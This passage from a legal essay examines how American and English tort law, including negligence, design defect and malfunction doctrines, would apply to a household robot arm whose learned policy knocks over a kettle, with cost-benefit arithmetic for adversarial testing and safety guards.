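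The American Law Institute (ALI), a body of lawyers whose summaries of the law carry great weight with judges, later adopted a similar position. Mukherjee and Chang quote its 1998 volume on product liability: "A seller is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal." The word "reasonable" leaves open whether the law requires an adversarial search or only ordinary trials.

*Borel* is weaker support for adversarial testing than it first appears. An expert witness testified that dozens of articles on asbestos and its effects had appeared before 1935, so the makers could have learned of the danger by reading. They lost because they had given no warning. Their failure to test helped show that they should have known of the danger, but nobody recovered damages for that failure itself. The court upheld a verdict of strict liability, although the same jury had cleared two of the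 makers of negligence. The court found this puzzling but let it stand, noting that strict liability and negligence are essentially similar in warning cases.

The duty to test is older than asbestos litigation. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held a car maker liable for a wheel it had bought from a reputable supplier. According to the headnote reproduced in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, the company could not sell the finished car without putting its components through "ordinary and simple tests". A robot company that buys its learned policy from an AI developer is in much the same position and can't assume that the developer's reputation will protect it, though it can still argue that an adversarial search is neither ordinary nor simple.

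### When the missing test is the whole complaint

A line of California cases looks like the opposite of *Borel*. Mildred Valentine received silicone breast implants in 1975, was diagnosed with lupus around 1976, and sued the manufacturer in 1992. One jury found for the company on strict liability, including failure to warn. A second jury found that the company had not been negligent in designing or making the implants, but voted nine to three that it had been negligent in testing or inspecting them. The jurors could not agree on whether that negligence had caused her illness, and the trial judge entered judgment for the company.

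In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1999), the California Court of Appeal upheld that decision. The court reasoned that testing has no legal significance apart from what the maker then does about design, manufacture and warnings. It relied on *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle* (1989), in which a federal judge in Minnesota observed that failing to test a product cannot by itself hurt anyone if the product is safely designed and made and carries an adequate warning.

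That seems right, and it conflicts with *Borel* less than it appears to. Even in *Valentine*, the court treated the company as having the best scientific and medical knowledge of the time. In both cases, testing bears on what the maker should have known, and liability then depends on a bad design or a missing warning. A lawyer for the person scalded by the kettle should therefore argue that the maker sold an arm without a guard, or without a warning about hot liquids, and that a reasonable test would have shown the need for one. That is a better argument than simply saying the maker didn't test.

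Valentine's lawyers also argued that long-term tests would have revealed dangers that nobody yet knew about. This argument causes more trouble for robot claims. The court answered that no California doctrine allowed liability to rest on "the unknown outcome of testing that was not done". The facts made this an easy answer, because by the second trial researchers had carried out more than 30 controlled studies of women with implants, and none had found a statistically significant risk of systemic disease.

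### The argument that available tests raise the standard

Someone who wants to show that a reasonable maker would have run an adversarial test, and that the failure to do so caused an injury, needs five premises:

1. The maker could have foreseen this type of failure.
2. A suitable method was available to this maker at the time.
3. The method would probably have found this failure.
4. The finding would have led to an affordable fix.
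5. The test would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to avert.

Each of these can be disputed, though none is absurd. An injured person who loses on any one of them will probably have to base the claim on something other than the missing test.

#### Was this type of failure foreseeable?

A maker will say that nobody could have predicted the sweep, since no engineer programmed it.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University who leads the ALI's project on civil liability for AI, said in a May 2026 podcast interview that a maker needs to foresee general patterns of behaviour but not the precise details, and that its safety obligations follow from those general categories of risk (Kaplinsky and Geistfeld, *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*). If a company trains a diagnostic system only on white men, for example, it can foresee that the system will do badly on other patients,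 even if it can't say which tumour the system will miss.

It is hard to decide how general the category may be. "The robot might hit something" is too broad, because it covers almost every accident and would make foreseeability meaningless, while "the robot might sweep a full kettle to the left of a blue cup" is too narrow to cover more than a few. A sensible category for the kettle arm is that it may reach through objects between it and its target, some of which will be hot, sharp or breakable. Anyone designing a kitchen robot could have thought of that, and published research has contained examples since RedVLA. This is probably the easiest of the five premises to establish.

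#### When does a research method become an ordinary precaution?

New testing methods appear faster than companies can adopt them, and many don't work outside the laboratory. A maker that had to try each one would never finish testing and release a robot. RedVLA dates from April 2026, so a maker that froze its network's weights that January could not have used it.

There is no fixed grace period for adopting a new safety tool. *The T.J. Hooper* suggests looking at whether the device was on sale, whether it was cheap and reliable, and whether anyone in the trade already used it. But Hand wrote in 1932 that an adequate radio "can now be got at small cost", although the barges had sunk in 1928. He had better evidence for the earlier date, since one line had fitted radios and both masters had sets of their own. A jury deciding a robot case in 2030 could easily apply the standards of the wrong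 year without having such evidence, and treat a tool that is routine by then as if it had been routine in 2026. The maker's lawyers should insist that the jury consider what was available at the date of release.

The date helps a maker less if the maker keeps releasing new versions. A company that retrains its network in November and sends the update to every kitchen has made a new release decision, with the testing methods available by then. How much of the method was new also matters, because RedVLA's testers triggered many of the harms just by placing objects by hand.

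Makers might also ask courts to judge them as professionals. The California Court of Appeal judged a blood bank that way in *Osborn v. Irwin Memorial Blood Bank* (1992), a case about a baby who contracted the AIDS virus from a transfusion in 1983. In *Wilson v. Irwin Mem'l Blood Bank* (1993), the court restated the rule that a patient who says a blood bank failed to safeguard its supply must show a breach of a professional standard of care. Professional standards usually rest on what other members of the profession do, so an industry in which nobody tests would be much safer from liability under that rule than under *The T.J. Hooper*.

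A court probably would not extend this to a company selling household machines, which resembles Buick much more than a hospital. Professional status would also help makers in some ways and hurt them in others. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to hold AI developers to the standard of a prudent expert, who understands how their models fail and acts on what their own systems predict. In their view, a developer who ignores warnings in its own logs is in a worse position than the owner of the tugs, who only failed to acquire a radio. This argument is persuasive against a maker that tested and did nothing about the results, but less useful against one that never tested and has no such logs.

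"No method was available" is a poor defence for a large maker that released a new policy in late 2026, but a good one for a small maker that released its robot in 2023. Most disputes will fall between these cases and will depend on whether the method worked on that kind of robot and what it would have cost to adapt.

#### Would the test have found this failure?

The claimant's problem here is that nobody ran the test. In *Simmons v. West Covina Medical Clinic* (1989), a California Court of Appeal case, parents sued a clinic that had not told them about a prenatal blood test. For the purposes of its motion, the clinic conceded negligence but argued that this made no difference because the test had only a 20% chance of detecting the child's condition. Claimants in civil cases ordinarily have to show that their version is more likely than not, so this kind of argument could defeat a claim that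 relies on a test that often misses.

With a robot, unlike a blood test or a breast implant, an expert can run the omitted test after the accident, on the same network and as many times as necessary, if the maker kept the weights it shipped. If 45 of 50 searches find the sweep, the outcome of the omitted test is no longer unknown in the sense that troubled the court in *Valentine*. But the maker controls most of the evidence, and if it has overwritten the old weights, the expert may have nothing to test.

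The maker's best reply is that the claimant's expert is testing with hindsight. The expert knows that a kettle fell over, so will naturally put a kettle on the counter. A fair reconstruction would use the hazards a competent tester would have listed before the accident, and the budget and software of the time. Even if that list omitted kettles, it might be enough to support the claim. If testing with bottles and mugs shows that the arm reaches straight through them, a competent engineer would worry about kettles too. But if the arm avoids bottles and knocks over only kettles, perhaps because of some quirk in how it responds to shiny metal, the claimant needs to explain why a kettle would have been on the list.

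#### Would the finding have led to a fix?

The maker can argue that even if it had seen the test result, it would have decided that kettles rarely get in the way and shipped the arm unchanged. It might add that retraining could have caused new failures, or that a guard would have stopped the robot too often for it to be useful. These last two points are worth taking seriously, since RedVLA's guard did interrupt some harmless work.

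A maker that argues it would have ignored the result, however, is in effect admitting a different kind of carelessness. The court asks what a reasonable maker would have done, and by Hand's formula a reasonable maker that knew about the sweep would have fitted a $300,000 guard to avert $1.8 million of harm. The maker could also have taken a cheaper precaution, such as telling owners to keep hot liquids out of the arm's reach, although many owners would forget.

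The objection is stronger when no good fix existed. If the only remedy was to withdraw the robot from sale, the claimant has to show that the danger outweighed all its benefits. Few household robots are likely to be that dangerous.

### What the test is worth

That leaves the cost. Let d be the probability that the test finds the sweep before release. The maker pays $0.5 million for the test in any case, and pays $0.3 million for the guard only if the test finds the sweep:

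expected cost = $0.5m + $0.3m × d

expected harm averted = $1.8m × d

Testing is justified when the harm it averts exceeds its cost. Here, $1.5m × d must exceed $0.5m, so d, the chance that the test finds the sweep, must be greater than one third. A test with a 40% chance is worth buying at this price, but one with a 30% chance isn't.

For a test at any other price, the threshold is the price divided by $1.5 million:

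| Cost of the test | Testing is justified if d exceeds |
|---|---|
| $1,500,000 | 100% (never) |
| $1,000,000 | 67% |
| $500,000 | 33% |
| $150,000 | 10% |
| $50,000 | 3.3% |

As tests become cheaper, a reasonable maker should run even an unreliable one. A maker that was right to skip a test one year may be careless to skip it two years later, even though its robot and the danger are the same. Much of the cost would be for simulating the maker's own robot, so testing the next version would cost less.

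Fleet size also matters. Suppose a start-up sells 5,000 of these arms instead of 50,000, and the guard still costs $6 per robot. The guard would then cost $30,000 and prevent $180,000 of harm, so even a test certain to find the sweep would be worth at most $150,000. On these figures, the start-up could reasonably decline a $500,000 test. This result is uncomfortable because each person in those 5,000 kitchens faces the same risk as if the start-up had sold 50,000 arms.

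This arithmetic assumes the sweep exists, but the maker doesn't know before testing whether its network has such a flaw. The figure for d therefore has to combine the chance that the flaw exists with the chance that the search would find it. If the maker thinks there is an even chance of a flaw this serious, and the search would catch it 80% of the time, d is 0.4 and the test is only just justified. On the other hand, the calculation counts only one danger, when the same search might also reveal trouble with knives and glass. It also leaves out the staff time spent on false alarms.

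A bigger problem for the argument is that the maker would save more by fitting the guard without testing. That would save a net $1.5 million, while testing first would save at most $1.0 million, even with a test that never misses. When a safeguard is cheap and obvious, an injured person has a stronger claim that the maker should have fitted it than that the maker should have tested. Testing matters most for dangers that nobody would otherwise have thought to guard against.

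Meeting the one-third threshold also doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover damages. Suppose the weights are no longer available and the claimant can offer only general probabilities. The guard prevents 60% of injuries, so the chance that testing would have prevented this particular injury is 0.6 × d, which is more than half only if d exceeds five sixths. If d were 0.6, skipping the test would be careless under Hand's formula, but the chance that the test would have prevented this injury would be only 36%. Every injured person could lose on causation, and the maker would then have no financial reason to test.

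Geistfeld considers this kind of result a serious problem. If nobody can ever prove causation, he argues, the maker in effect has no duty, and people have a right without a remedy, which is problematic under several state constitutions. But he doesn't want to excuse claimants from proving causation merely because it is difficult. As of May, his project had not yet examined causation in depth, but he expects it to be among the project's most contentious issues. He suspects that some cases will need targeted strict liability rules.

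Rerunning the test largely solves this problem if the evidence has been preserved. An expert can simulate the accident with a guard fitted and see whether the guard stops the arm. The court then has evidence about this particular injury rather than an average across all injuries.

### English law

English courts have no AI statute to apply to such a case, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads the civil side of the Court of Appeal, thinks they can manage without one. Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026. The final version followed a consultation in January and February. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce still holds that the existing law of contract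 and tort will govern in most cases. The drafters expanded the analysis in places but left their position largely unchanged, the same source says.

Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out that the statement covers unintended harms and does not bind any court. It may still be influential. Tom Whittaker, who was in the expert group that advised the drafters, notes that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities (Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*).

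According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the developers of general-purpose AI models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the line. A company that supplies a general model to robot makers could rely on that. The maker of the kettle arm would find that harder, because it chose to put the model in a kitchen and could foresee what kitchens contain.

Legal IT Insider also reports that professionals may be liable for failing to use AI when a competent member of their profession would have used it. The drafters had professional services in mind, but several programs that search for robot failures are AI tools, so a claimant could try to extend the reasoning to a developer who tested without them. Because the developer would be compared with competent colleagues, it would matter how many other developers use such tools. At present an English claimant could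 name a few research groups and one large developer, which is probably too few to establish what a competent robot maker ordinarily does.

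## American design defect and the safer alternative design

An injured person who sues over a missing test has to prove what the test would have found. A design defect claim avoids this problem because the court compares the robot the maker sold with a safer one it could have sold.

### The rule in section 2(b)

The best-known version of the rule is section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the ALI published in 1998. Under it, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks of harm and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. The injured person has to identify the alternative. For the kettle arm, the obvious candidate is the same arm with a monitoring guard.

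Courts don't have to follow the Restatement's requirement that claimants show a reasonable alternative design. Catherine Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the requirement especially demanding and notes that courts have not widely adopted it. Most courts do apply some form of risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if a safer, feasible design was worth its added cost and lost usefulness. The difference matters most to claimants who have no alternative to offer. They usually lose under section 2(b), but a looser test may still let the jury weigh the product's dangers against its benefits.

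In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the judges repeated a list of seven factors that the torts scholar John Wade had drawn up for this weighing:

1. how useful the product is to its user and the public
2. how likely it is to cause injury, and how serious the injury would be
3. whether a safer substitute would meet the same need
4. whether the maker could remove the danger without spoiling the product or making it too expensive
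5. whether users could avoid the danger by taking care
6. whether users would know about the danger
7. whether the maker could spread the loss through its prices or insurance

The maker's ability to remove the danger matters most for the kettle arm. Makers often argue that users could have known about the danger and avoided it, but that argument is weaker when the victim is a guest who was making tea and never gave the robot an instruction. Loss-spreading favours almost every claimant, so it rarely helps distinguish a good design from a bad one.

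### Consumer expectations in California

California courts let a claimant prove a design defect in either of two ways. The rule comes from the case of Ray Barker, who was standing in for the regular driver of a high-lift loader at a building site in 1970. He was lifting lumber on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped, and falling lumber hit him. His expert said the loader should have had outriggers to steady it, and a seat belt and roll bar so he could have stayed in the cab. The defence experts replied that a seat belt would have made the loader more dangerous by slowing the driver's escape.

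In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the California Supreme Court reversed a jury verdict for the defendants because the trial judge had defined a defect too narrowly. The court set out two alternative tests. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit standard, the claimant has to show only that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

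The judges put that burden on the maker because it holds most of the technical evidence about feasibility and cost. They added that a maker who took reasonable precautions can still be liable if the jury decides, with hindsight, that the design is unsafe. A person scalded by the kettle would therefore much rather sue in California than in a state that follows section 2(b) strictly.

In *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test, which could have displaced the risk-benefit test because few people expect a product to hurt them. Terri Soule broke both ankles when a Datsun skidded into her Camaro. She said the Camaro's front wheel had collapsed and smashed the floor into her feet. The court held that people don't know from everyday experience how a wheel bracket should behave in such a crash, so the jury should have weighed risks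 and benefits instead. It let her $1.65 million award stand because both sides had argued the case as an engineering dispute.

After *Soule*, the consumer expectations test applies only where ordinary users share a minimum assumption about safety, and experts may not testify about that assumption. The kettle arm is a fairly good candidate for the test. Most people don't know how a VLA works, but they know that a robot arm shouldn't knock boiling water off a counter to reach a cup. The judges in *Soule* also discussed an earlier case about a loading-dock plate that flew apart and injured a worker. The lower court had imagined a juror thinking, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that." The arm's sweep seems closer to the flying plate than to the Camaro's bracket in *Soule*.

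Relying on this test alone would still be risky. Mallory Harcourt relied on it alone after her two-year-old climbed into her new Tesla Model X and started it, and the car hit Harcourt. In *Harcourt v. Tesla*, the California Court of Appeal (2026) held that the test did not apply and upheld the trial judge's decision to end her case. The judges in *McCabe v. American Honda*, by contrast, thought drivers might well have minimum expectations of an air bag, and let the claimant pursue both tests.

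### The kettle arm without a test

The guard costs $300,000 and averts $1.8 million of harm, so it passes the Hand formula. In a negligence claim, however, the maker could reply that it didn't know about the sweep and had no reason to look for it. A design claim evaluates the arm itself, so an arm without the guard can be defective no matter how many searches the maker ran, if the risk was foreseeable and the guard was feasible.

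Causation is also easier to prove, because the claimant no longer has to show that a test would have found the sweep. If the guard prevents 60% of scalds, it would more likely than not have prevented this one. The maker can respond with evidence about the particular accident, for example that the kettle was already falling before any guard could have reacted. *Soule* supports that defence, because the California Supreme Court said that a defect is not a legal cause of an injury that would have happened without it.

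The maker's better argument is that the guard would make the robot less useful. The guard's benefit, minus its purchase price, is $1.5 million across 150,000 robot-years, or $10 per robot per year. If its false alarms inconvenience the average owner by more than that, the arm without a guard could be the better design. Suppose each arm fetches 100 cups a year. If the guard spoils 4% of those fetches, it is worth having only if each spoiled fetch costs the owner less than $2.50 in inconvenience. If it spoils 10%, the limit falls to $1, and many people would pay that much to avoid getting up.

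In the 10% case, owners across the fleet would lose about 333,000 cups for every scald the guard prevented. The risk-utility test requires a jury to consider that loss, though a jury looking at a burned child may not care about it. The claimant can respond by proposing a better guard, such as one that intervenes only when something hot, sharp or breakable is in the way.

### What counts as an alternative to a learned policy

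A robot's design includes its network's weights, the software around the network, the body and any limits the maker puts on its use. A claimant could try to avoid the design rules by calling the sweep a manufacturing defect. The judges in *Barker* said that such a defect can be a departure from the maker's intended result, and nobody at the company intended the arm to hit kettles. This argument is probably too broad, because it would also make a loader's tipping over a manufacturing defect.

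#### Retraining

The most natural alternative design is the same arm with its network retrained on demonstrations that include kettles, so that it reaches around them. Retraining can be cheap, as the RoboART experiment suggests, but new weights can alter everything the arm does. For example, an arm that learns to keep away from kettles might also swing a knife closer to somebody's face.

American courts have met this objection in cases about cars. In *Self v. General Motors*, which the judges in *Barker* relied on, a passenger was hurt when a car's fuel tank exploded in a crash. The jury had to consider whether a different tank position would have prevented that explosion and whether it would have caused more injuries in other, more common crashes. General Motors made a similar argument in *Soule*. Its experts said that the Ford Mustang's bracket was not distinctly safer in every kind of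 collision, and that a newer Ford had adopted the Camaro's design.

Suppose retraining the kettle arm costs $200,000 and eliminates the sweep, but introduces a new fault that injures eight people over the life of the fleet. These figures, like the others in the example, are invented.

| Design | Harm from scalds | Harm from the new fault | Cost of the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm as sold | $3.0m | none | none | $3.0m |
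| Arm with guard | $1.2m | none | $0.3m | $1.5m |
| Retrained arm, new injuries cost $400,000 each | none | $3.2m | $0.2m | $3.4m |
| Retrained arm, new injuries cost $20,000 each | none | $0.16m | $0.2m | $0.36m |

Retraining can be the best option in the table or the worst, depending on what new fault it introduces. A claimant who proposes it therefore needs evidence of how the retrained network behaves in general, and a video of it avoiding a kettle isn't enough. The maker also needs evidence if it argues that the new fault would be worse than the original. If it regularly sends customers retrained networks, it has a weak defense in saying only that retraining might break something.

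#### A guard

A guard avoids most of this dispute because it leaves the network unchanged. It is also easier for an outside expert to propose, since describing what the guard should do doesn't require access to the maker's training data. The guard built from the failures in RedVLA shows that one can be made, although it stopped only some of the staged harms.

Sometimes the safeguard is already in the machine. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) describes the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, enough time to stop, but Uber had disabled the automatic braking. Uber settled with her relatives. Marchant and Bazzi expect more disputes of this kind, because an automated vehicle senses so much that somebody can argue it should have avoided almost any crash. A claimant could make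 the same argument about a robot with four cameras.

A guard must also make the robot safer overall. An arm that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil over someone's lap, or while pinning someone's fingers, could cause a worse injury than the one the guard was meant to prevent. The defence experts in *Barker* made a similar point about seat belts.

#### A conventional stop or a speed limit

Factories have long used safety-rated stops, in which a sensor and a simple controller halt a machine when someone comes too close. These stops work independently of any learned policy, and engineers design them to fail very rarely. Since a sweep can scald only someone nearby, such a stop would prevent nearly all the injuries. But it would also halt the arm whenever its owner came to the counter, which is often when the owner wants it to work.

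A speed limit would keep the arm running, but it would mainly give people time to step back. A full kettle weighs perhaps 2.5 kilograms and will slide or tip under a push of roughly 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. Even a slow, gentle arm can push that hard, so a limit that makes blows to the body harmless may do nothing to prevent a spill of boiling water.

Agility Robotics has faced a similar trade-off in warehouses. Earlier versions of its humanoid, Digit, had to work behind physical barriers. In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). An Agility executive said that customers can't put 150 robots into a warehouse if each one needs its own plexiglass enclosure. That is a good argument about usefulness, but it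 also means that the barrier is a known, working alternative that the company chose to remove.

Digit 5 relies on new sensors and AI algorithms to recognise when people are close. It can then stop or sit down to avoid a collision, and it uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves. Agility says a software-based safety mechanism controls this response in real time. The Claims Journal story mentions no safety standard, independent certificate or measured rate of missed detections. If only a learned detector triggers the stop, the robot won't stop for a person the detector fails to recognise. An expert would want to know whether a simpler sensor backs up the detector.

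The story also reports that humanoids with legs are less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled machines. Someone hurt by a falling Digit could therefore propose wheels as the alternative design. Agility would presumably answer that some jobs need legs. Its robots have logged more than 65,000 hours with customers, but earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence of how safely Digit 5 works without barriers.

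#### A narrower permitted use, and *Benavides v. Tesla*

The maker could also leave the arm as it is and limit where it works, for example by selling it for laundry rooms instead of kitchens. The software would have to keep the arm from running in a kitchen, because a sentence in the manual wouldn't be enough. The court in *Barker* held that a design has to be safe for reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, and owners will obviously try the arm in the kitchen.

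A Florida jury considered a similar question in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a close comparison even though it concerned driver assistance, where the driver was still supposed to watch the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) recounts. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

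The claimants argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and monitored their attention better, and that its warnings were inadequate. In August 2025 the jury found for them on both design and warnings, and held Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim.

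Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July the Chamber and its allies filed a brief opposing what they call a duty to adopt non-standard automotive features. Florida's attorney general also wants the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cut would leave about $128 million in punitive damages.

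The Chamber's complaint that the features were non-standard resembles the tug owner's point that most of the trade had no radios. If the Eleventh Circuit accepts the complaint, robot makers will have a useful precedent against anyone who argues that they should have fitted a guard no competitor uses. If the verdict stands, it will be an example of a jury blaming a maker for how it let people use a machine, even when a careless user was mostly at fault. Either way, the case will be of limited use for learned failures, because much of the dispute was about a distracted driver, whereas the person scalded by the kettle had no controls to neglect.

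### Dangers nobody knew about and designs nobody had

Ausness points out in *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!* that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had no seats, seat belts, brakes or landing gear. It was very dangerous by modern standards, but it would be strange to call its design defective for lacking equipment that nobody had yet developed. Courts have found it harder to decide cases about products whose dangers nobody had yet discovered.

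The New Jersey Supreme Court took the harshest position on makers in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). Workers sued asbestos companies for failing to warn them, and the companies replied that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. The court assumed this was true but still rejected the defence, because strict liability concerns the product and not the maker's fault. It also doubted that juries could work out what scientists might have discovered decades earlier, and noted that the state of the art partly depends on how much an industry spends on safety research, so makers shouldn't benefit from having spent too little.

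That last reason applies well to learned failures, which ordinary trials can easily miss. But the New Jersey court soon confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances in *Feldman*, a case about an antibiotic that turned Carol Feldman's teeth grey after she took it as a small child. The court reasoned that a "warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing," and held that a maker has to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about.

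*Feldman* still held makers to an expert's knowledge, as in *Borel*, and required them to prove that information about the danger was not reasonably available or obtainable. That burden of proof could decide a robot case in which the old weights are gone and nobody can rerun the test. Under *Feldman*'s rule for warning claims, uncertainty about what a missing test would have shown counts against the maker, whereas in a California negligence claim it counts against the injured person.

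Sometimes people understand the danger but have no practical way to remove it. New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.40D-4*, a model jury instruction, quotes a statute the state later passed on this. Subject to some exceptions, a maker isn't liable for a design if, when the product left its control, there was no practical and technically feasible alternative that would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function.

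The leading Texas case shows how much people can disagree about whether a safer design was "feasible". Samuel Bailey's fishing boat hit a submerged tree stump in May 1973 and threw him into the water. The motor kept running, and the propeller killed him. His family said the boat should have had a kill switch, which cuts the motor when the driver falls out. Racing boats had used homemade versions for 30 years, and an inventor had applied for a patent on a simple one in January 1973. But he kept the idea secret until he received the patent in 1974, and several witnesses said no such switch was on sale when the dealer sold the boat.

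In *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* (1980), the jury found that a boat without an automatic cut-off was not defective. The Texas Supreme Court majority held that the jury had been right to hear the dealer's evidence that cut-offs were not on sale at the time. It distinguished industry custom from the state of the art, which covers the scientific knowledge, economic feasibility and practicalities of the time. The majority said the best evidence that an alternative was feasible is that somebody was using it, but a claimant can also show that makers were capable of developing it. A separate opinion objected that a cut-off could easily and cheaply have been fitted to Bailey's boat, and that cut-offs were not on sale only because of the boat industry's habits.

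The objection is stronger against a robot maker than against a boat dealer. Boatland assembled and sold boats, and could plausibly say that it had no kill switch to fit. A company that trains its own policies also writes the software around them, so it can't easily excuse a missing guard by saying that no shop sold one. It can still argue that in 2026 guards existed mainly as research code, and that making one reliable would have taken longer than the claimant supposes. The *Boatland* majority accepted that a known invention may take time to put into use, which supports that argument.

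### What testing adds to a design claim

A claimant can win a design defect case without mentioning adversarial testing, but test results make several parts of the case easier to prove. For example, Section 2(b) covers only foreseeable risks, and a university's published results can show that a risk was foreseeable even if the maker never ran any tests.

Tests can also show that a fix was feasible. Trials of the shipped network with a guard added show whether the guard works and how often it interrupts harmless jobs. That interruption rate decided whether the guard was worth $10 a year, and without trials both sides would have to guess it.

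For retraining, the original and retrained networks should face the same tests, including ordinary jobs and hazards that were not used in the retraining. A maker with these records may be able to prove that the alternative it rejected was worse, which defeats the claim under section 2(b) if the claimant has nothing else to offer. California has no rule requiring adversarial testing, but the maker there has to justify its design, and a company that never tested may have no evidence to do so.

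### Which AI injuries belong under product liability

All this assumes that a learned policy counts as a product. Courts have traditionally kept services out of strict liability and have hesitated to extend it to intangibles such as software. Sharkey wants them to consider instead whether the technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm. A robot arm is an easy case under either approach because it is a physical machine that leaves the production line with its policy installed. A remote operator who takes over the arm is harder to classify, because that work looks like a service, and courts usually judge services under negligence. An accident during a handover could require both strict liability and negligence rules.

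Sharkey would also extend liability to companies that supply an AI model as a component of someone else's product. Ketan Ramakrishnan, by contrast, gives a qualified defence of negligence as the law for people who develop and release general-purpose models. The two views conflict less over the kettle arm's maker than over the company that supplied its AI model, which may also have sold that model for drones and call centres.

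Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that different AI harms need different rules, and they are probably right. A chatbot that defames someone raises different problems from a car that hits someone. They think treating all AI as a product, or all of it as a service, would be unworkable, and would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the setting. They also argue that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing why an AI system did what it did, is less of an obstacle than many people think. A jury can decide that a robot arm needed a guard without knowing which of the model's weights made the arm reach for a cup.

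Sharkey's *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) takes American drug regulation as its model. Drug companies run trials before approval, but some dangers appear only when many more people take the drug, and lawsuits help reveal them. Sharkey expects AI liability to produce safety information in the same way while regulators are still deciding what to require. On this view, a maker's duties continue after the sale, and Sharkey rejects the idea that developers can red-team a model before release, document the work and then ignore the risks that emerge in use.

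## Malfunction rules and fleet safety records

Design defect claims often become disputes between engineers, which a person scalded by a robot may not be able to afford. American lawyers have two ways of judging a robot by what it does, without comparing designs. Under a malfunction rule, the court infers from the accident that something was wrong with the robot. Under a fleet-safety rule, so far only a proposal, the court would look at the combined record of every robot running the same software, and the individual accident would hardly matter.

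### Letting the accident prove the defect

In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. Nobody could explain the fall, and the defendant argued that there could be no liability without direct evidence. Chief Baron Pollock disagreed, holding that some accidents are themselves evidence of negligence. Lawyers still call this rule by his Latin phrase, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2019) notes that almost every American state recognises it. Claimants have relied on it in cases about runaway parked cars, escalators and an airliner's autopilot.

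Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third)* contains the product liability version, usually called the malfunction doctrine. It lets a court infer that a defect caused the harm if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and wasn't caused solely by something other than a defect that existed at the time of sale. The claimant doesn't have to identify the flaw or propose a reasonable alternative design.

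The kettle arm probably meets the first condition, since household machines that work properly don't tip boiling water over people. To meet the second, the claimant has to address other obvious causes, such as somebody bumping the arm or sliding the kettle into its path at the last moment. Timing may also be a problem if the sweep arrived in a software update months after the sale. A sensible court would treat the update as a new distribution of the product, but the claimant's lawyer would have to argue for that.

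Casey thinks this kind of proof works unusually well for robots because they record what they sense and do. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their collisions. Between 2014 and September 2018 they reported at least 120, and in 86 the car was driving itself. According to Casey, the authorities assigned blame every time without access to the car's software, largely because of its data recorders. The kettle arm's log could likewise show that the kettle was in plain view of the cameras, that the arm never slowed down and that no remote operator was controlling it.

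The California results offer claimants limited encouragement. Almost all the blame fell on human drivers, so a good log can defeat a claim as easily as prove it. Investigators can also use traffic law to determine who should have given way, but no equivalent rules exist for kitchens.

The maker's best reply is that the arm didn't malfunction, because it did exactly what its network had learned, whereas Pollock's barrel did something that barrels don't normally do. The claimant can answer that the arm wasn't sold to knock over kettles. To choose between these arguments, a court has to decide what the arm was supposed to do.

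Prior testing does little to help the maker under section 3, because the court is deciding whether the arm was defective, not whether its maker was careful. Test results can still be evidence of what happened. If 500 searches with kettles never produced a sweep, it is more believable that somebody pushed this kettle.

### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

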